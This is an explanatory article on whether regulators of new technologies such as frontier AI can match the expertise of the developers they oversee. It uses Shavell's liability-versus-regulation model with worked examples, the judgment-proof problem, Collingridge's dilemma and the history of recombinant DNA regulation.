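# Regulators' expertise in emerging technologies, and the private-sector pay that draws specialists away from government

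## Why safety regulation relies on expert agencies, and the argument that new technologies undermine it

Governments usually leave the detailed regulation of dangerous products and activities to specialised agencies. A common justification is that an agency's staff, after years of work on one hazard, know more about it than legislators, judges or the public, and so can write better safety rules. A new technology may undermine this arrangement, because the people who understand it best tend to work for the companies developing it, which can pay far more than a government can. In response, some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) want to regulate it by other means, while others want governments to build stronger agencies.

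A regulatory agency is a public body that a legislature has given power over an industry or a type of hazard. It sets specific requirements, checks whether firms meet them and penalises those that do not. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) gives the example of the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which crashes cars with dummies inside into walls, publishes the crash data and sets national standards. Other agencies deal with a problem that cuts across industries, such as pollution or discrimination at work. The lawyer Matthew Scherer points out in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2016) that a single agency may combine a legislature's power to set policy, a court's power to settle competing claims and an executive's power to enforce.

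### Rules before harm and payment after it

Ex ante regulation consists of rules that a public body sets and enforces before harm occurs. Liability is the duty to pay for harm after it occurs, and courts decide who pays and how much, mostly under tort law. For example, ex ante regulation might require a car manufacturer to fit brakes that meet a published standard before it can sell the car. Under liability alone, the manufacturer could fit any brakes, but people hurt when the brakes failed could sue, and the prospect of paying them would give the company a reason to take care in advance.

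Under liability, a company uses its own knowledge to choose its precautions, whereas under ex ante regulation an agency has to know beforehand what a good brake is. For this reason, Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, includes the difference in knowledge between a public authority and private parties among the four factors that should decide between liability and regulation.

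In the American system, as Scherer describes it, courts do not begin to form liability rules for a new technology until it has hurt someone and that person has sued, and years may pass before the highest courts settle those rules. Litigation is good at establishing what happened in one accident, because each side can force the other to hand over design documents. But the evidence concerns the feature that caused the injury, so a judge and jury may never consider how risky the technology is as a whole. *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* (Schwartzstein and Shleifer, 2009) adds that court errors make lawsuits unpredictable, which discourages firms from entering a market or innovating. Society may therefore gain by gathering information about firms' riskiness beforehand and setting standards based on it.

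Regulators can act before harm occurs, but making a rule can take a long time. A US federal agency that wants a new rule must prepare a regulatory analysis, win the approval of a White House office and invite public comment, and by then the product may already have caused harm or gone out of date. The roles of regulation and lawsuits also sometimes overlap. According to *Product Safety Regulation and the Law of Torts*, American courts have made themselves into "little regulatory agencies" in cases about toxic substances, faulty products and medical malpractice.

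### Why legislatures delegate technical questions

A legislature could write technical standards into its statutes, but its members are generalists who learn about technical subjects mainly from lobbyists and from committee hearings that most of their colleagues do not attend. They are also short of time. Scherer notes that after the 2012 elections, the Democratic Party's campaign committee for the House of Representatives advised new members to spend four to five hours a day on fundraising and outreach calls. That was about twice the time party leaders expected them to spend on hearings, votes and meetings with constituents.

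In the United States, delegation to agencies gained ground in the Progressive Era of the early twentieth century and again in the Great Depression, when industrialisation seemed to have outrun what legislatures could handle. James Landis, dean of Harvard Law School and one of the most vocal defenders of the new agencies, argued in 1938 that expertise comes only from people able and willing to "devote fifty-two weeks a year, year after year, to a particular problem". An agency can recruit staff who already know the field, and its narrow mission keeps them working on it, whereas a judge may hear a pesticide case one week and a contract dispute the next.

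Agencies can also collect evidence that nobody else has. Judges and juries must generally decide on the record that the two sides present, whereas an agency can open its own investigation and require reports from a whole industry. An agency that receives crash reports from every carmaker, for example, can spot a pattern too faint to show up in any single company's data. This is the main way a regulator might come to know more than the firms it regulates, even if each firm employs better engineers.

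Expert agencies also provide continuity. *Certified Safe* (2024), which outlines a system of official approval for advanced AI, notes that a regulator builds up private expertise over time. Staff who have reviewed fifty applications can compare the fifty-first with all of them.

Legislatures value agencies for their expertise, but also for their distance from electoral politics and their ability to act before anyone gets hurt. Some questions in safety regulation are about values rather than technical matters, such as how much risk a society should accept in return for a benefit. Scherer would leave that question to elected representatives.

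### Expertise advantage and information asymmetry

A regulator's expertise advantage is how much more it knows than the regulated firms about a risk and how to reduce it. The advantage is negative when the firms know more. Information asymmetry means that one party knows something relevant that the other does not. The ideas overlap, but they call for different remedies. Suppose a company has tested its product for a dangerous defect and kept the results to itself. A law can end that asymmetry by forcing the company to hand over the results, but it cannot give the agency's staff the skill to judge whether the test was good.

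Whether a regulator has an expertise advantage also depends on whom it is compared with. Landis and the scholars who followed him mostly compared agencies with legislatures and courts, and Scherer uses "expertise advantage" in that older sense. An agency may know far more about brakes than any judge and still know less than a brake manufacturer. The comparison with the manufacturer matters more when choosing between regulation and liability, because under liability the manufacturer chooses the precautions.

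### The argument from new technologies

Most recent versions of the argument concern frontier AI, and a few names recur in them. Frontier AI developers are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is a Commerce Department body that tests models under voluntary agreements with their developers. It now appears on NIST's page as the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. UK AISI, the AI Security Institute, is a British government body that studies the risks of advanced AI and develops and tests ways to reduce them. The EU AI Office is the unit in the European Commission that enforces the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models.

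Scherer gave the core of the argument in a few sentences, before most of these bodies existed. Agencies normally have the edge in expertise, he wrote, but that edge "may actually wane" when a technology is new or changing fast. The only people able to judge its risks may then be the researchers developing it. Because they are few, they can command a premium in the private sector, and so they are less likely to join an agency in the very period when it would benefit most from having them. Spelled out in full, and carried on to a policy conclusion, the argument has six steps:

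1. The case for safety regulation rests partly on the regulator knowing more than the firms and people who create or bear a risk.
2. Early in a technology's life, its developers hold the knowledge needed to assess its risks.
3. People carry much of that knowledge in their heads, so an agency must hire those people to get it.
4. Industry pay keeps them out of agencies.
5. The regulator's expertise advantage therefore shrinks, or turns negative.
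6. Regulation should therefore give way to other tools, or change its form.

The claim about developers' knowledge (2) is older than the debate over AI. The legal scholar Mary Lyndon wrote in 1995, in a passage that Scherer cites, that at early stages of innovation "only researchers involved in R&D have this knowledge". *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the point to AI companies, which have more information about their models than outsiders do and have it earlier. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes Maureen Ohlhausen, a former member of the US Federal Trade Commission, on obstacles other than secrecy. A regulator has to learn both the present state of an industry and where it is heading, the knowledge is scattered among many firms and some of it is latent, and what the regulator gathers can soon go out of date. Scherer thought AI posed a particular difficulty of this kind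 because the dominant approach to research had changed several times in six decades. An agency's experts on one generation of systems might struggle to assess the next.

Hiring matters to the argument (3) because some knowledge is tacit, meaning that people acquire it by doing the work and cannot easily write it down. If developers could write down everything that mattered, an agency could demand the documents, and salaries would matter much less. *Safety cases for frontier AI* states that some of what developers know may be difficult to convey even when the law requires them to share information.

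On the claim that pay keeps specialists away (4), *Law Proofing the Future* cites a finding of "a severe shortage of federal staff with AI expertise", with uncompetitive pay as one cause. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points to slow hiring as well as fixed government pay scales. *Certified Safe* reports that about 15% of Americans work in government, compared with around 9% of people with doctorates and about 5% of those with doctorates in AI. It does not attribute this to money alone, citing a 2020 report from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University. That report found that AI PhDs ranked government below both universities and industry for growth opportunities, for colleagues and professional culture, and for the chance to pursue their research interests. Background checks and security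 clearances may also deter people. A broader version of the premise is therefore that specialists stay out of government because of everything industry offers, including pay. Raising government salaries would answer the narrow version, but much of the broader one might still hold.

The loss of the expertise advantage (5) follows from these claims only if the agency cannot get the knowledge another way, such as from academic consultants, staff on loan or its own tests. If it does follow, the agency may have problems beyond poorly designed rules. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) warns that too little expertise weakens enforcement and raises the risk of regulatory capture, in which an agency serves the industry it regulates instead of the public. Von Knebel's *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, a policy brief for the Canadian AI institute Mila, says this can happen when companies overwhelm an agency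 with complex material or pass on only the evidence that suits them. If the agency cannot check what it receives, it comes to depend on the companies it oversees.

The policy conclusion (6) has a stronger and a weaker version. In the stronger version, government regulators should give way to liability or private oversight. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* argues that competing private governance bodies would cope better than a single government regulator. In the weaker version, the regulator stays but its job changes. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) proposes that developers work out adequate safety practices themselves, while regulators get information and expertise from them and build up their own. *Regulatory Markets* (2023) proposes that governments license private regulators and monitor their results, but concedes that governments would still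 need to recruit technical experts to do this.

### What the conclusion needs besides the premises

Steps 2 to 5 are empirical claims about who knows what, how much of that knowledge exists only in people's heads, what specialists earn and where they choose to work. Evidence from AI or other industries could support or refute them. Step 1 combines a claim about what justifies regulation with the factual assumption that regulators of older industries knew more. Step 6 is a recommendation, and it follows from step 5 only with further assumptions.

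One of these, which is not obvious, is that whatever replaces the regulator needs the missing knowledge less. Lyndon wrote that courts, as well as agencies, lack expertise while a technology is new. Private auditors would have to recruit from the same small pool of specialists. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* acknowledges that experts are hard to hire for frontier AI governance, whether public or private, and suggests only that the government may have more difficulty.

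The conclusion also assumes that the companies with the knowledge will use it to protect other people, but a company may know how to make a product safer without having a reason to pay for it. *From Principles to Rules* observes that if frontier AI causes large harms to people outside the company, the company's incentives differ from the public's, and its developers need close oversight however much they know.

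Finally, anyone who accepts step 5 must assume that governments cannot close the gap at a price worth paying. Several writers recognize the same shortage but recommend the opposite policy. *Frontier AI Regulation* treats adequate staffing of regulators as crucial, and von Knebel calls for real capacity inside government, with safeguards on what it borrows from industry. In The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Policy and Practice on AI’s Frontier*, John Nay and Troy Paredes, who both work for the AI company Norm Ai, say agencies should hire more computer scientists and engineers.

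Scherer's own proposal shows that the last step of the argument need not follow from the one before it. He says agencies may lack expertise just when they need it most, yet he recommends a new federal agency to certify AI systems. Companies could release a system without a certificate, but they would face strict liability, which means paying for any harm it caused even if they had been careful. Makers and operators of certified systems would face only limited liability.

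## When a regulator knows enough for regulation to beat liability

Scherer's plan would combine a regulator with the threat of lawsuits. More than thirty years earlier, Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, worked out a theory of when each does better and when to use both. The regulator's knowledge is only one of its four considerations. A regulator that knows less about every firm than the firm itself does can still do better than the courts if firms could often avoid paying for the harm they cause.

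### Shavell's four considerations

Shavell compares regulation and liability by asking who knows more about the risk, whether the party that causes harm could pay for it, whether that party would face a lawsuit, and how much each system costs to run.

Private parties usually know more than regulators about the risks of their own activities. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, gives the example of a homeowner chopping down a tree in the backyard. A regulator would know little about the chance that this tree will hit that neighbour's garage, whereas the homeowner can see both. People learn about an activity's dangers by doing it and know what extra care would cost them, while an agency would have to watch everyone all the time to know as much.

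A regulator can know as much as private parties when the danger is obvious, as with driving fast through a school zone, or when the right precaution is easy to learn, as with pasteurising milk. It may know more than they do when judging the risk takes special expertise. Shavell's examples are environmental and health risks, which may require medical, epidemiological or ecological knowledge. A factory owner who handles a solvent every day learns how to avoid spills, but not whether the solvent causes cancer twenty years later. A regulator can pay for one study and apply the result to every factory, while a single company has little reason to fund research that its competitors can use for free.

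So a firm usually knows more about its own circumstances, while a regulator may know more about the general science of a hazard. Those who make the argument from new technologies go further than Shavell and claim that developers know more about both.

Regulation has an advantage over liability when a firm could not pay for the harm it causes or might escape a lawsuit. A hotel fire or a dam collapse can easily do more damage than the owner could pay for. Victims may not sue because they cannot trace the harm to its source. Someone with lung cancer, for example, may not know whether it came from the workplace, medical X-rays or neither. The harm may also take decades to appear, or be spread so thinly that no single victim finds a lawsuit worthwhile. A safety rule still binds the firm in these cases, because the firm must comply before anything goes wrong.

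Liability tends to cost less to run than regulation, because courts spend money on a case only after an accident, whereas an agency has to check firms that would never have hurt anyone. Shavell (2012) shows that this makes the negligence rule, under which a firm pays only if it took too little care, cheaper to enforce than regulation. It also helps explain why courts look at a firm's conduct in more detail than inspectors do. *Product Safety Regulation and the Law of Torts* points out that the saving is largest for very rare accidents. But each lawsuit is expensive. Shavell (2008), in *Liability for Accidents*, cites estimates that the liability system spends a dollar or more on administration for every dollar a victim receives.

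After weighing all four factors, Shavell concludes that the existing approach is broadly sensible in leaving most everyday accidents to liability and using regulation for the major hazards to health and the environment.

### The model

Shavell's formal model covers the first three considerations and leaves out administrative cost. It has five quantities:

- *x* is what a firm spends on care.
- *p(x)* is the probability of an accident, which falls as the firm spends more, though each further dollar helps less.
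- *h* is the harm an accident would do, which differs between firms.
- *q* is the probability that the victim sues after an accident.
- *y* is the firm's assets, and so the most it can pay.

Each firm knows its own *h*. The regulator knows how *h* varies across the industry but not which firms are dangerous, so it must set one level of care, *s*, for every firm.

The cost to society of one firm's activity is its spending on care plus the expected harm, *x + p(x)h*. The regulator's best choice is the *s* that minimises *s + p(s)* × (average *h*), which is the ideal level of care for a firm of average danger. Safer firms then spend too much on care and more dangerous firms too little.

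Shavell assumes strict liability, under which a firm pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Each firm therefore chooses its spending on care, *x*, to minimise *x* + *p(x)* × *q* × (the smaller of *h* and *y*), where *p(x)* is the probability of an accident, *q* the probability of being sued, *h* the harm and *y* the firm's assets. Firms that could do more harm take more care, which a uniform standard cannot achieve. But if victims sometimes fail to sue, or the harm exceeds the firm's assets, the firm expects to pay less than the harm it does and spends too little on preventing it.

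Liability makes use of what firms know but weakens their incentive to take care. Regulation maintains that incentive, though it ignores differences between firms. It does better than liability when firms are much alike, when victims seldom sue or when firms have few assets. Shavell wrote in the journal version, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984), that neither is necessarily better than the other.

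### A worked example

Suppose *p(x)* = 1/(1 + *x*), with all amounts in thousands of dollars. A firm that spends nothing on care is certain to have an accident. One that spends 9 has a 10% chance, and one that spends 19 has a 5% chance.

The cost to society is *x + h*/(1 + *x*). One more unit of care costs 1 and reduces expected harm by *h*/(1 + *x*)². The total is lowest where these are equal, so the ideal level of care is √*h* − 1. The cost to society at that level is 2√*h* − 1.

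Suppose half the firms have an *h* of 100 and the other half an *h* of 400. The ideal levels of care are 9 and 19. With that care, the total cost to society would be 19 and 39, or 29 on average. The regulator knows only that *h* averages 250, so it requires every firm to spend √250 − 1, or 14.8. Expected harm then averages 250/15.8, or 15.8, and the standard costs society 14.8 + 15.8 = 30.6.

The next case replaces the standard with liability and assumes that victims sue half the time (*q* = 0.5) and that firms can pay in full. A firm that would do harm of 100 expects an accident to cost it only 50, so it spends √50 − 1, or 6.1. A firm that would do harm of 400 expects to pay 200, so it spends √200 − 1, or 13.1. The table shows the resulting costs and two further cases, with totals calculated from unrounded figures.

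| Case under liability, *q* = 0.5 | Harm *h* | Firm expects to pay per accident | Care | Expected harm | Cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar firms | 100 | 50 | 6.1 | 14.1 | 20.2 |
| | 400 | 200 | 13.1 | 28.3 | 41.4 |
| Very different firms | 25 | 12.5 | 2.5 | 7.1 | 9.6 |
| | 475 | 237.5 | 14.4 | 30.8 | 45.2 |
| Very different firms with assets of 100 | 25 | 12.5 | 2.5 | 7.1 | 9.6 |
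| | 475 | 50 | 6.1 | 67.2 | 73.2 |

With harms of 100 and 400, liability costs society (20.2 + 41.4)/2 = 30.8 on average. The standard costs 30.6, so regulation wins narrowly.

In the second case the harms are 25 and 475. The average is still 250, so the regulator sets the same standard at the same average cost of 30.6. Because it cannot tell the firms apart, it makes both spend 14.8, although the safer firm should spend 4 and the more dangerous one 20.8. Under liability each firm adjusts its spending to its own harm, and the average cost is (9.6 + 45.2)/2 = 27.4. Unlike in the first case, liability now costs less than regulation.

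In the third case the harms are the same, but no firm has assets of more than 100. The safer firm behaves as before. The more dangerous firm can lose at most 100 however much damage it does, and it expects a lawsuit only half the time, so it acts as if an accident would cost it 50. It cuts its care from 14.4 to 6.1, and its expected harm more than doubles. The average cost of liability rises to (9.6 + 73.2)/2 = 41.4, so regulation again does better, even though the regulator knows no more than before and still cannot tell the two firms apart.

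### How much the regulator needs to know

The same example shows how accurate the regulator has to be. Suppose it has to guess the average harm, which is 250. In the first case, its standard beats liability only if its guess lies between 200 and about 312. In the second, even a perfect estimate of the average does worse than liability. In the third, where firms cannot pay damages, any guess between 50 and 1,250 beats liability, so the regulator could be wrong by a factor of almost five in either direction.

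Liability also works better when victims are more likely to sue. With harms of 100 and 400, and firms that can pay in full, liability does better than a uniform standard once victims sue in more than about 52% of cases. With harms of 25 and 475, the threshold falls to about 31%, because a uniform standard does worse when the harms are further apart.

In the same example, if the regulator could see each firm's *h* and set a separate standard for each, the average cost would fall from 30.6 to 29.0 in the first case and to 25.8 in the second and third. Expertise that lets an agency tell firms apart is thus worth three times as much when the firms are very different. In an industry whose products and dangers are much the same from firm to firm, an agency can do nearly as well with a sound estimate of the average.

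Liability is therefore not necessarily better when the regulator knows less than the firms do. That also depends on how much the firms differ, how often victims would sue and how much the firms could pay.

### The judgment-proof problem

Lawyers call someone judgment-proof if they cannot pay in full for the harm they cause. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) examines how this affects incentives. A person with $30,000 in assets will treat an accident that creates $100,000 in liability the same as one that creates $30,000, since either would take everything they own.

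Shavell gives the example of an electricity company with assets of $100 million that is considering building a nuclear plant that could cause losses in the billions. Because the company would bear only a small part of the loss from an accident, it may build the plant when it should not, and then spend too little on safety. Regulation can correct the spending on safety directly, but a company that meets the safety rules still does not pay for the remaining risk, so it may build too many plants. Shavell adds that regulation helps only as far as the authority can devise suitable rules.

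A firm expects to lose less from causing harm if it cannot pay the full damages or might escape a lawsuit. *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, by Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, proposes separating these two problems, which earlier writers had described in the same terms. The distinction matters because the problems have different remedies. If victims sue only half the time, courts can double the damages so that a firm expects to pay for the full harm on average. Shavell gives the general rule of multiplying damages by 1/*q*, where *q* is the probability of a lawsuit. In the second case of the worked example, this would bring every firm to its ideal level of care and reduce the cost of liability from 27.4 to 25.8. In the third case it would barely help, reducing the cost from 41.4 to 41.1, because a firm with assets of 100 cannot pay the original damages of 475, let alone 950.

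Firms with few assets have little reason to buy liability insurance voluntarily. If the person with $30,000 bought cover for the full $100,000, seven-tenths of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on the victim. A government can make insurance compulsory, and the premium then makes the firm pay for the risk it creates. Whether the firm also takes more care depends on how well the insurer can observe its precautions. An insurer can check whether a nuclear plant has a safety device, but may not be able to tell how well the company trains its operators. If the insurer cannot observe care at all, a fully insured firm has no financial reason to take any. Compulsory insurance therefore still depends on expertise outside the firm, in this case the insurer's.

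A government could instead require firms to own a minimum amount of assets. Shavell (2004), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, finds that this may work better than compulsory insurance when insurers cannot observe how much care firms take. But an asset requirement can also keep out firms that ought to be in business. Suppose a chemical plant could cause several million dollars of damage but is so unlikely to have an accident that the expected loss is $100,000. Requiring $2 million in assets would exclude an owner with less, even one willing and able to pay the $100,000. A government could also extend liability to other parties, such as a parent company, if they have assets and some control over what the firm does.

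The problem shrinks as firms' assets grow. In the worked example with harms of 25 and 475, liability beats the standard once firms have assets of about 267, a little over half the worst harm. The result depends on the size of firms' assets relative to the possible damage, which is one of the points in dispute over liability for frontier AI.

### Why Shavell favours using both

When regulation and liability are used together, a firm has to meet the regulator's standard and also pay for any harm it causes. Firms that could do a lot of damage will often spend more on safety than the standard requires, because they fear a lawsuit. The regulator can then set the standard to suit less dangerous firms, since liability gives the others a reason to exceed it.

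In the first case of the worked example, the best joint standard is 9, the ideal level for the safer firm. The more dangerous firm still spends 13.1 because of its liability. The average cost is 30.2, lower than with either method alone. In the second case, the best joint standard is 4, well below the 14.8 the regulator would choose without liability.

| Case | Ideal care for every firm | One standard | Liability | Both |
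|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harms of 100 and 400 | 29.0 | 30.6 | 30.8 | 30.2 |
| Harms of 25 and 475 | 25.8 | 30.6 | 27.4 | 27.1 |
| Harms of 25 and 475, assets of 100 | 25.8 | 30.6 | 41.4 | 30.6 |

In the third case, liability adds nothing. Liability alone would lead the more dangerous firm to spend only 6.1, so the regulator has to keep the standard at 14.8, and no firm spends more than that.

Shavell's numerical example in the 1983 paper follows the same pattern. Firms could cause from $10,000 to $100,000 of harm, and a regulator acting alone would require each to spend $86.12 on care. When firms can also be sued, the best standard depends on their assets and the chance of a lawsuit. With assets of $80,000 and a 90% chance of a lawsuit, it is $70, and it affects only the few firms whose accidents would do less than about $13,000 of harm. With assets of $70,000 and a 65% chance, it rises to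 $76. With $60,000 and 50%, it returns to $86.12, and liability makes no difference.

Shavell also considers a regulator that knows something firms do not. In this case, the harm from an accident has two parts. One depends on the firm's circumstances, and only the firm knows it. The other is the same for all firms, and only the regulator knows whether it is $0, $10,000 or $20,000. Shavell assumes the regulator cannot simply tell firms, because some information about risk is too complex or technical to pass on easily. If firms have assets of $80,000 and face a 90% chance of a lawsuit, liability alone still beats regulation alone at all three levels. Adding a standard to liability improves the outcome when the common part is $10,000 or $20,000, but not when it is zero, because firms then overestimate the danger and already take more than enough care.

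An agency can be worth having if it knows one important thing about a hazard, even if firms know more about everything else. Shavell sees existing law as roughly consistent with using regulation and liability together. Many risky activities are subject to both, people tend to regard regulatory requirements as minimums, and a firm that has met them can generally still lose a lawsuit.

### When firms cannot predict the courts

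The model assumes strict liability, under which a court needs to know only how much harm the firm did. But negligence is the more common rule in practice, and it also requires the court to determine how much care would have been ideal and how much the firm took. Judges then need much of the technical knowledge that regulators were faulted for lacking.

If courts identify the ideal level of care correctly, negligence gives firms a stronger incentive than strict liability, because a firm that takes enough care pays no damages. But negligence does not solve the problem in the third case above. The more dangerous firm would have to spend 20.8 on care to avoid liability, while spending 6.1 and risking its assets costs it only 13.1 in total.

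In *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (1987; later version in the *American Economic Review*, 1990), Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen examine what happens when firms cannot predict the level of care a court will demand. They object that Shavell's case for using regulation and liability together depends on firms going unsued or being unable to pay. In his model, liability alone would work perfectly if every victim sued and every firm could pay. They argue that it would still go wrong, because a firm chooses its precautions before it knows what the court will consider enough.

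A firm taking the ideal level of care would save the full cost of a precaution by doing slightly less, but would pay for the added risk only if the court found it negligent. Doing less would also make the court more likely to find the firm negligent and make it pay for the whole accident. Let *C′* be the cost of the last unit of care, *A* the expected accident losses, *R* the probability that the court finds the firm negligent, and *f* the probability density the firm assigns to the court's standard lying exactly at the ideal level. The firm spends too little on care if *C′*(1 − *R*) is greater than *A* × *f*, and too much if it is smaller.

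When a firm has only a vague idea of how much care courts will demand, *f* is small, because a little more care hardly changes its chance of losing a lawsuit. The firm then tends to spend too little on precautions. When it knows roughly what courts will demand, a little more care greatly reduces its chance of losing, so it overspends to leave a margin. Kolstad and colleagues give car accidents as an example of well-settled standards and genetic engineering, which was new when they wrote, as an example of great uncertainty. A firm may also spend too little because precautions are very expensive, or because it expects courts to be more lenient than they are.

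A regulator can help by setting a minimum level of care. Kolstad and colleagues assume that firms will not expect a court to demand less than the regulator does, so raising the minimum makes firms expect stricter courts. Even firms already above it then spend more on care. This helps if firms were spending too little, but does harm if they were already spending too much. The best minimum is below the ideal level of care, because uncertainty about the courts leads firms to make up the difference.

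Even to set the best low minimum, an agency has to know both the ideal level of care and how far firms would fall short of it. Kolstad and colleagues assume that the agency makes no mistakes, and leave regulatory error for later work. Their result still poses a problem for the argument from new technologies, because they expect liability alone to produce too little care there. They suggest that regulation alone might be best for a harm so new that its effects are unclear but possibly catastrophic, if nobody could win a lawsuit over it.

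### What the models leave out

Shavell's model treats what the regulator and firms know as fixed. The regulator cannot hire a specialist, run a test or demand a firm's records, and a firm never has to pay to find out how dangerous it is. The model can show what better information would be worth, but not whether an agency could get it at that price, so it cannot show whether higher government salaries would be worth paying.

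Even the uninformed regulator in the model knows how harm varies across the industry and how much each dollar of care reduces the chance of an accident, and each firm knows its own *h* exactly. Under shared ignorance, nobody has this information, which weakens the case for liability too. Suppose that in the second case above, the firm whose accidents would do harm of 475 believes the figure is 25. It would spend only 2.5 on care, and the average cost under liability would rise from 27.4 to 73.2. A regulator that knew the average harm would still keep the average cost at 30.6, but if it also believed that harm was 25 for every firm, it would set a standard of 4 and the average cost would be 54. The model doesn't show whether firms or regulators are more likely to be wrong about a new hazard.

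The model also assumes that firms choose their level of care once, and that neither they nor the regulator learns from accidents or near misses. In reality, a court case can reveal facts and an agency can revise a rule. How quickly these happen matters a great deal for a technology that changes every year, and even more if the first serious accident could be a disaster.

Shavell's model also assumes that the regulator sets the best standard it can, free of political pressure, though he acknowledges that interest groups influence the real choice between regulation and liability. *Regulation, competition, and the social control of business* argues that bias and outside pressure can affect courts as well as agencies, so which works better depends on how the particular institution is designed. If lobbying lowered the standard in the third case from 14.8 to 4, regulation alone would cost 54, more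 than the 41.4 that liability costs even against firms that cannot pay. Combining the lowered standard with liability for those firms would cost 41.1.

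## What developers of a new technology know that regulators do not

Shavell's models take what firms and regulators know as given, but for a new technology, who knows what is in dispute. Von Knebel states the second premise of the argument strongly, writing that the expertise needed to govern frontier technologies sits "almost entirely" within the companies that governments want to regulate. This may be true of expertise about a product's design but not about the dangers it creates. For example, a company can know every detail of how it trained an AI model but very little about the weapons someone might try to build with the model's help.

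### Four kinds of knowledge

Judging the safety of a new technology takes at least four kinds of knowledge, and different people tend to have each kind. The table uses a new battery for electric bicycles as an example.

| Kind of knowledge | Example | Who usually has it early on | How a regulator can get it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about the product | The battery's chemistry, and how many prototypes caught fire | The developer | Demand the records |
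| Skill in building and testing it | Telling from a voltage curve which cells will fail | The developer's engineers | Hire them, or learn by practice |
| The hazards it could worsen | How fire spreads through a block of flats | Fire services and fire researchers | Ask another public body |
| Effects across society | Whether people will charge it in the hallway, blocking the way out | Nobody | Study how people use it |

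Developers can pass on facts about a product more easily than the skill of making it work. In a 1974 study, the sociologist Harry Collins looked at British laboratories that were trying to copy a new kind of gas laser. None succeeded from published papers alone, and those that got a laser working had all dealt personally with people who already had one. A regulator may not need all of a developer's skill, though, because testing a battery is a different job from inventing one.

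Knowledge of hazards usually predates the technology, and governments often have much of it in their public-health institutes, weapons laboratories and emergency services. The technology's effects across society depend on what millions of people do with the product, so no one can know them at first. Once people start using it, the developer may be the first to learn of these effects, because it can see how its customers use the product.

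### Shared ignorance and Collingridge's dilemma

The information asymmetry between a regulator and a developer is what the regulator would learn if it could read every file in the company and question every engineer. Anything it still did not know would be shared ignorance, which only research can reduce.

An agency that hires a company's best engineer gains what that engineer knows. If the engineer doesn't know how dangerous the product is either, the agency has hired someone able to investigate, and it must pay for the investigation as well as the engineer's salary.

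In *Position*, Reuel, Soder and colleagues (2024) compared AI rules in the European Union, the United States and China with the technical methods then available, and found many gaps in knowledge that developers shared with regulators. The EU AI Act, for example, requires companies to evaluate their most capable models with tools that reflect "the state of the art". But for many risks no evaluation existed, and researchers were unsure how well the existing evaluations measured what they were meant to measure. There was also no way to verify whether a company was training a large model. Forcing companies to disclose what they knew would not have filled these gaps.

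A company can also choose to stay ignorant by skipping a cheap test whose result might be unwelcome. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research that found a habit of "strategic overlooking of 'uncomfortable knowledge'" in Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima accident. A regulator can end this kind of ignorance by ordering the test, although from outside it looks much like shared ignorance.

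David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a different problem in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. While a technology is young, a society can change it cheaply but cannot foresee what it will want to change. By the time the harm is plain, people have built so much around the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. In the early 1900s, a British royal commission thought the most serious problem with motor cars was the dust they raised from untarred roads. Nobody could then foresee how cars would change cities, and by the time the effects were clear, millions of people lived in suburbs that depended on cars.

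Collingridge's dilemma is that people learn more about a technology's effects as they use it, but the technology also becomes harder to change. This is a problem of timing, unlike information asymmetry and shared ignorance. Even an agency that employed every expert in the field would face it, because some of the evidence comes only from widespread use. Research before release is less helpful for predicting these effects than for answering a question such as whether a chemical causes cancer.

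Collingridge advised choosing options that are easy to reverse and actively looking for signs of error, rather than relying on better forecasting. For AI, this would favour models that a company runs on its own computers, since the company can withdraw them. It cannot recall a model once the public has downloaded its weights, the numbers that make up the trained system.

### Recombinant DNA: practitioners judge the risk

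Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms, which lets them put a frog's gene into a bacterium, for instance. Biologists in California worked out the main methods in the early 1970s. One of them, Paul Berg of Stanford University, had planned to insert DNA from a monkey virus into the bacterium *E. coli*. The virus causes tumours in rodents, and *E. coli* lives in the human gut. Other biologists warned that the experiment could be dangerous, and Berg postponed it.

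In July 1974, Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking researchers everywhere to observe a moratorium on experiments that would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, or that would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself inside bacteria. In February 1975, about 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions matched to its estimated risk. Researchers would use physical barriers and strains of bacteria unlikely to survive outside the laboratory. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US government funder of biomedical research, issued guidelines based on this approach in 1976.

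The case supports the premise in part, since the practitioners spotted the danger, paused their own work and drafted the precautions. They had product facts and laboratory skill, but the main question was whether a gut bacterium carrying a foreign gene could start an epidemic. That was a question for specialists in infectious disease, few of whom had come to Asilomar. At a meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in 1977, such specialists concluded that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to become an epidemic germ. NIH scientists then tested one of the original fears by putting DNA from a mouse tumour virus into *E. coli* and exposing mice to the bacteria. The DNA was far less infectious in this form than the virus itself. The NIH began to relax its guidelines in 1979.

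The participants in 1975 therefore lacked the same knowledge that the government lacked, and research supplied most of it in about five years. The participants also had an interest in getting back to work, and the organisers kept biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda. When Harvard University planned a laboratory for higher-risk experiments, the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held hearings and appointed a panel of residents, none of them molecular biologists. After months of study, the panel reached its own judgement and approved the research with some extra precautions.

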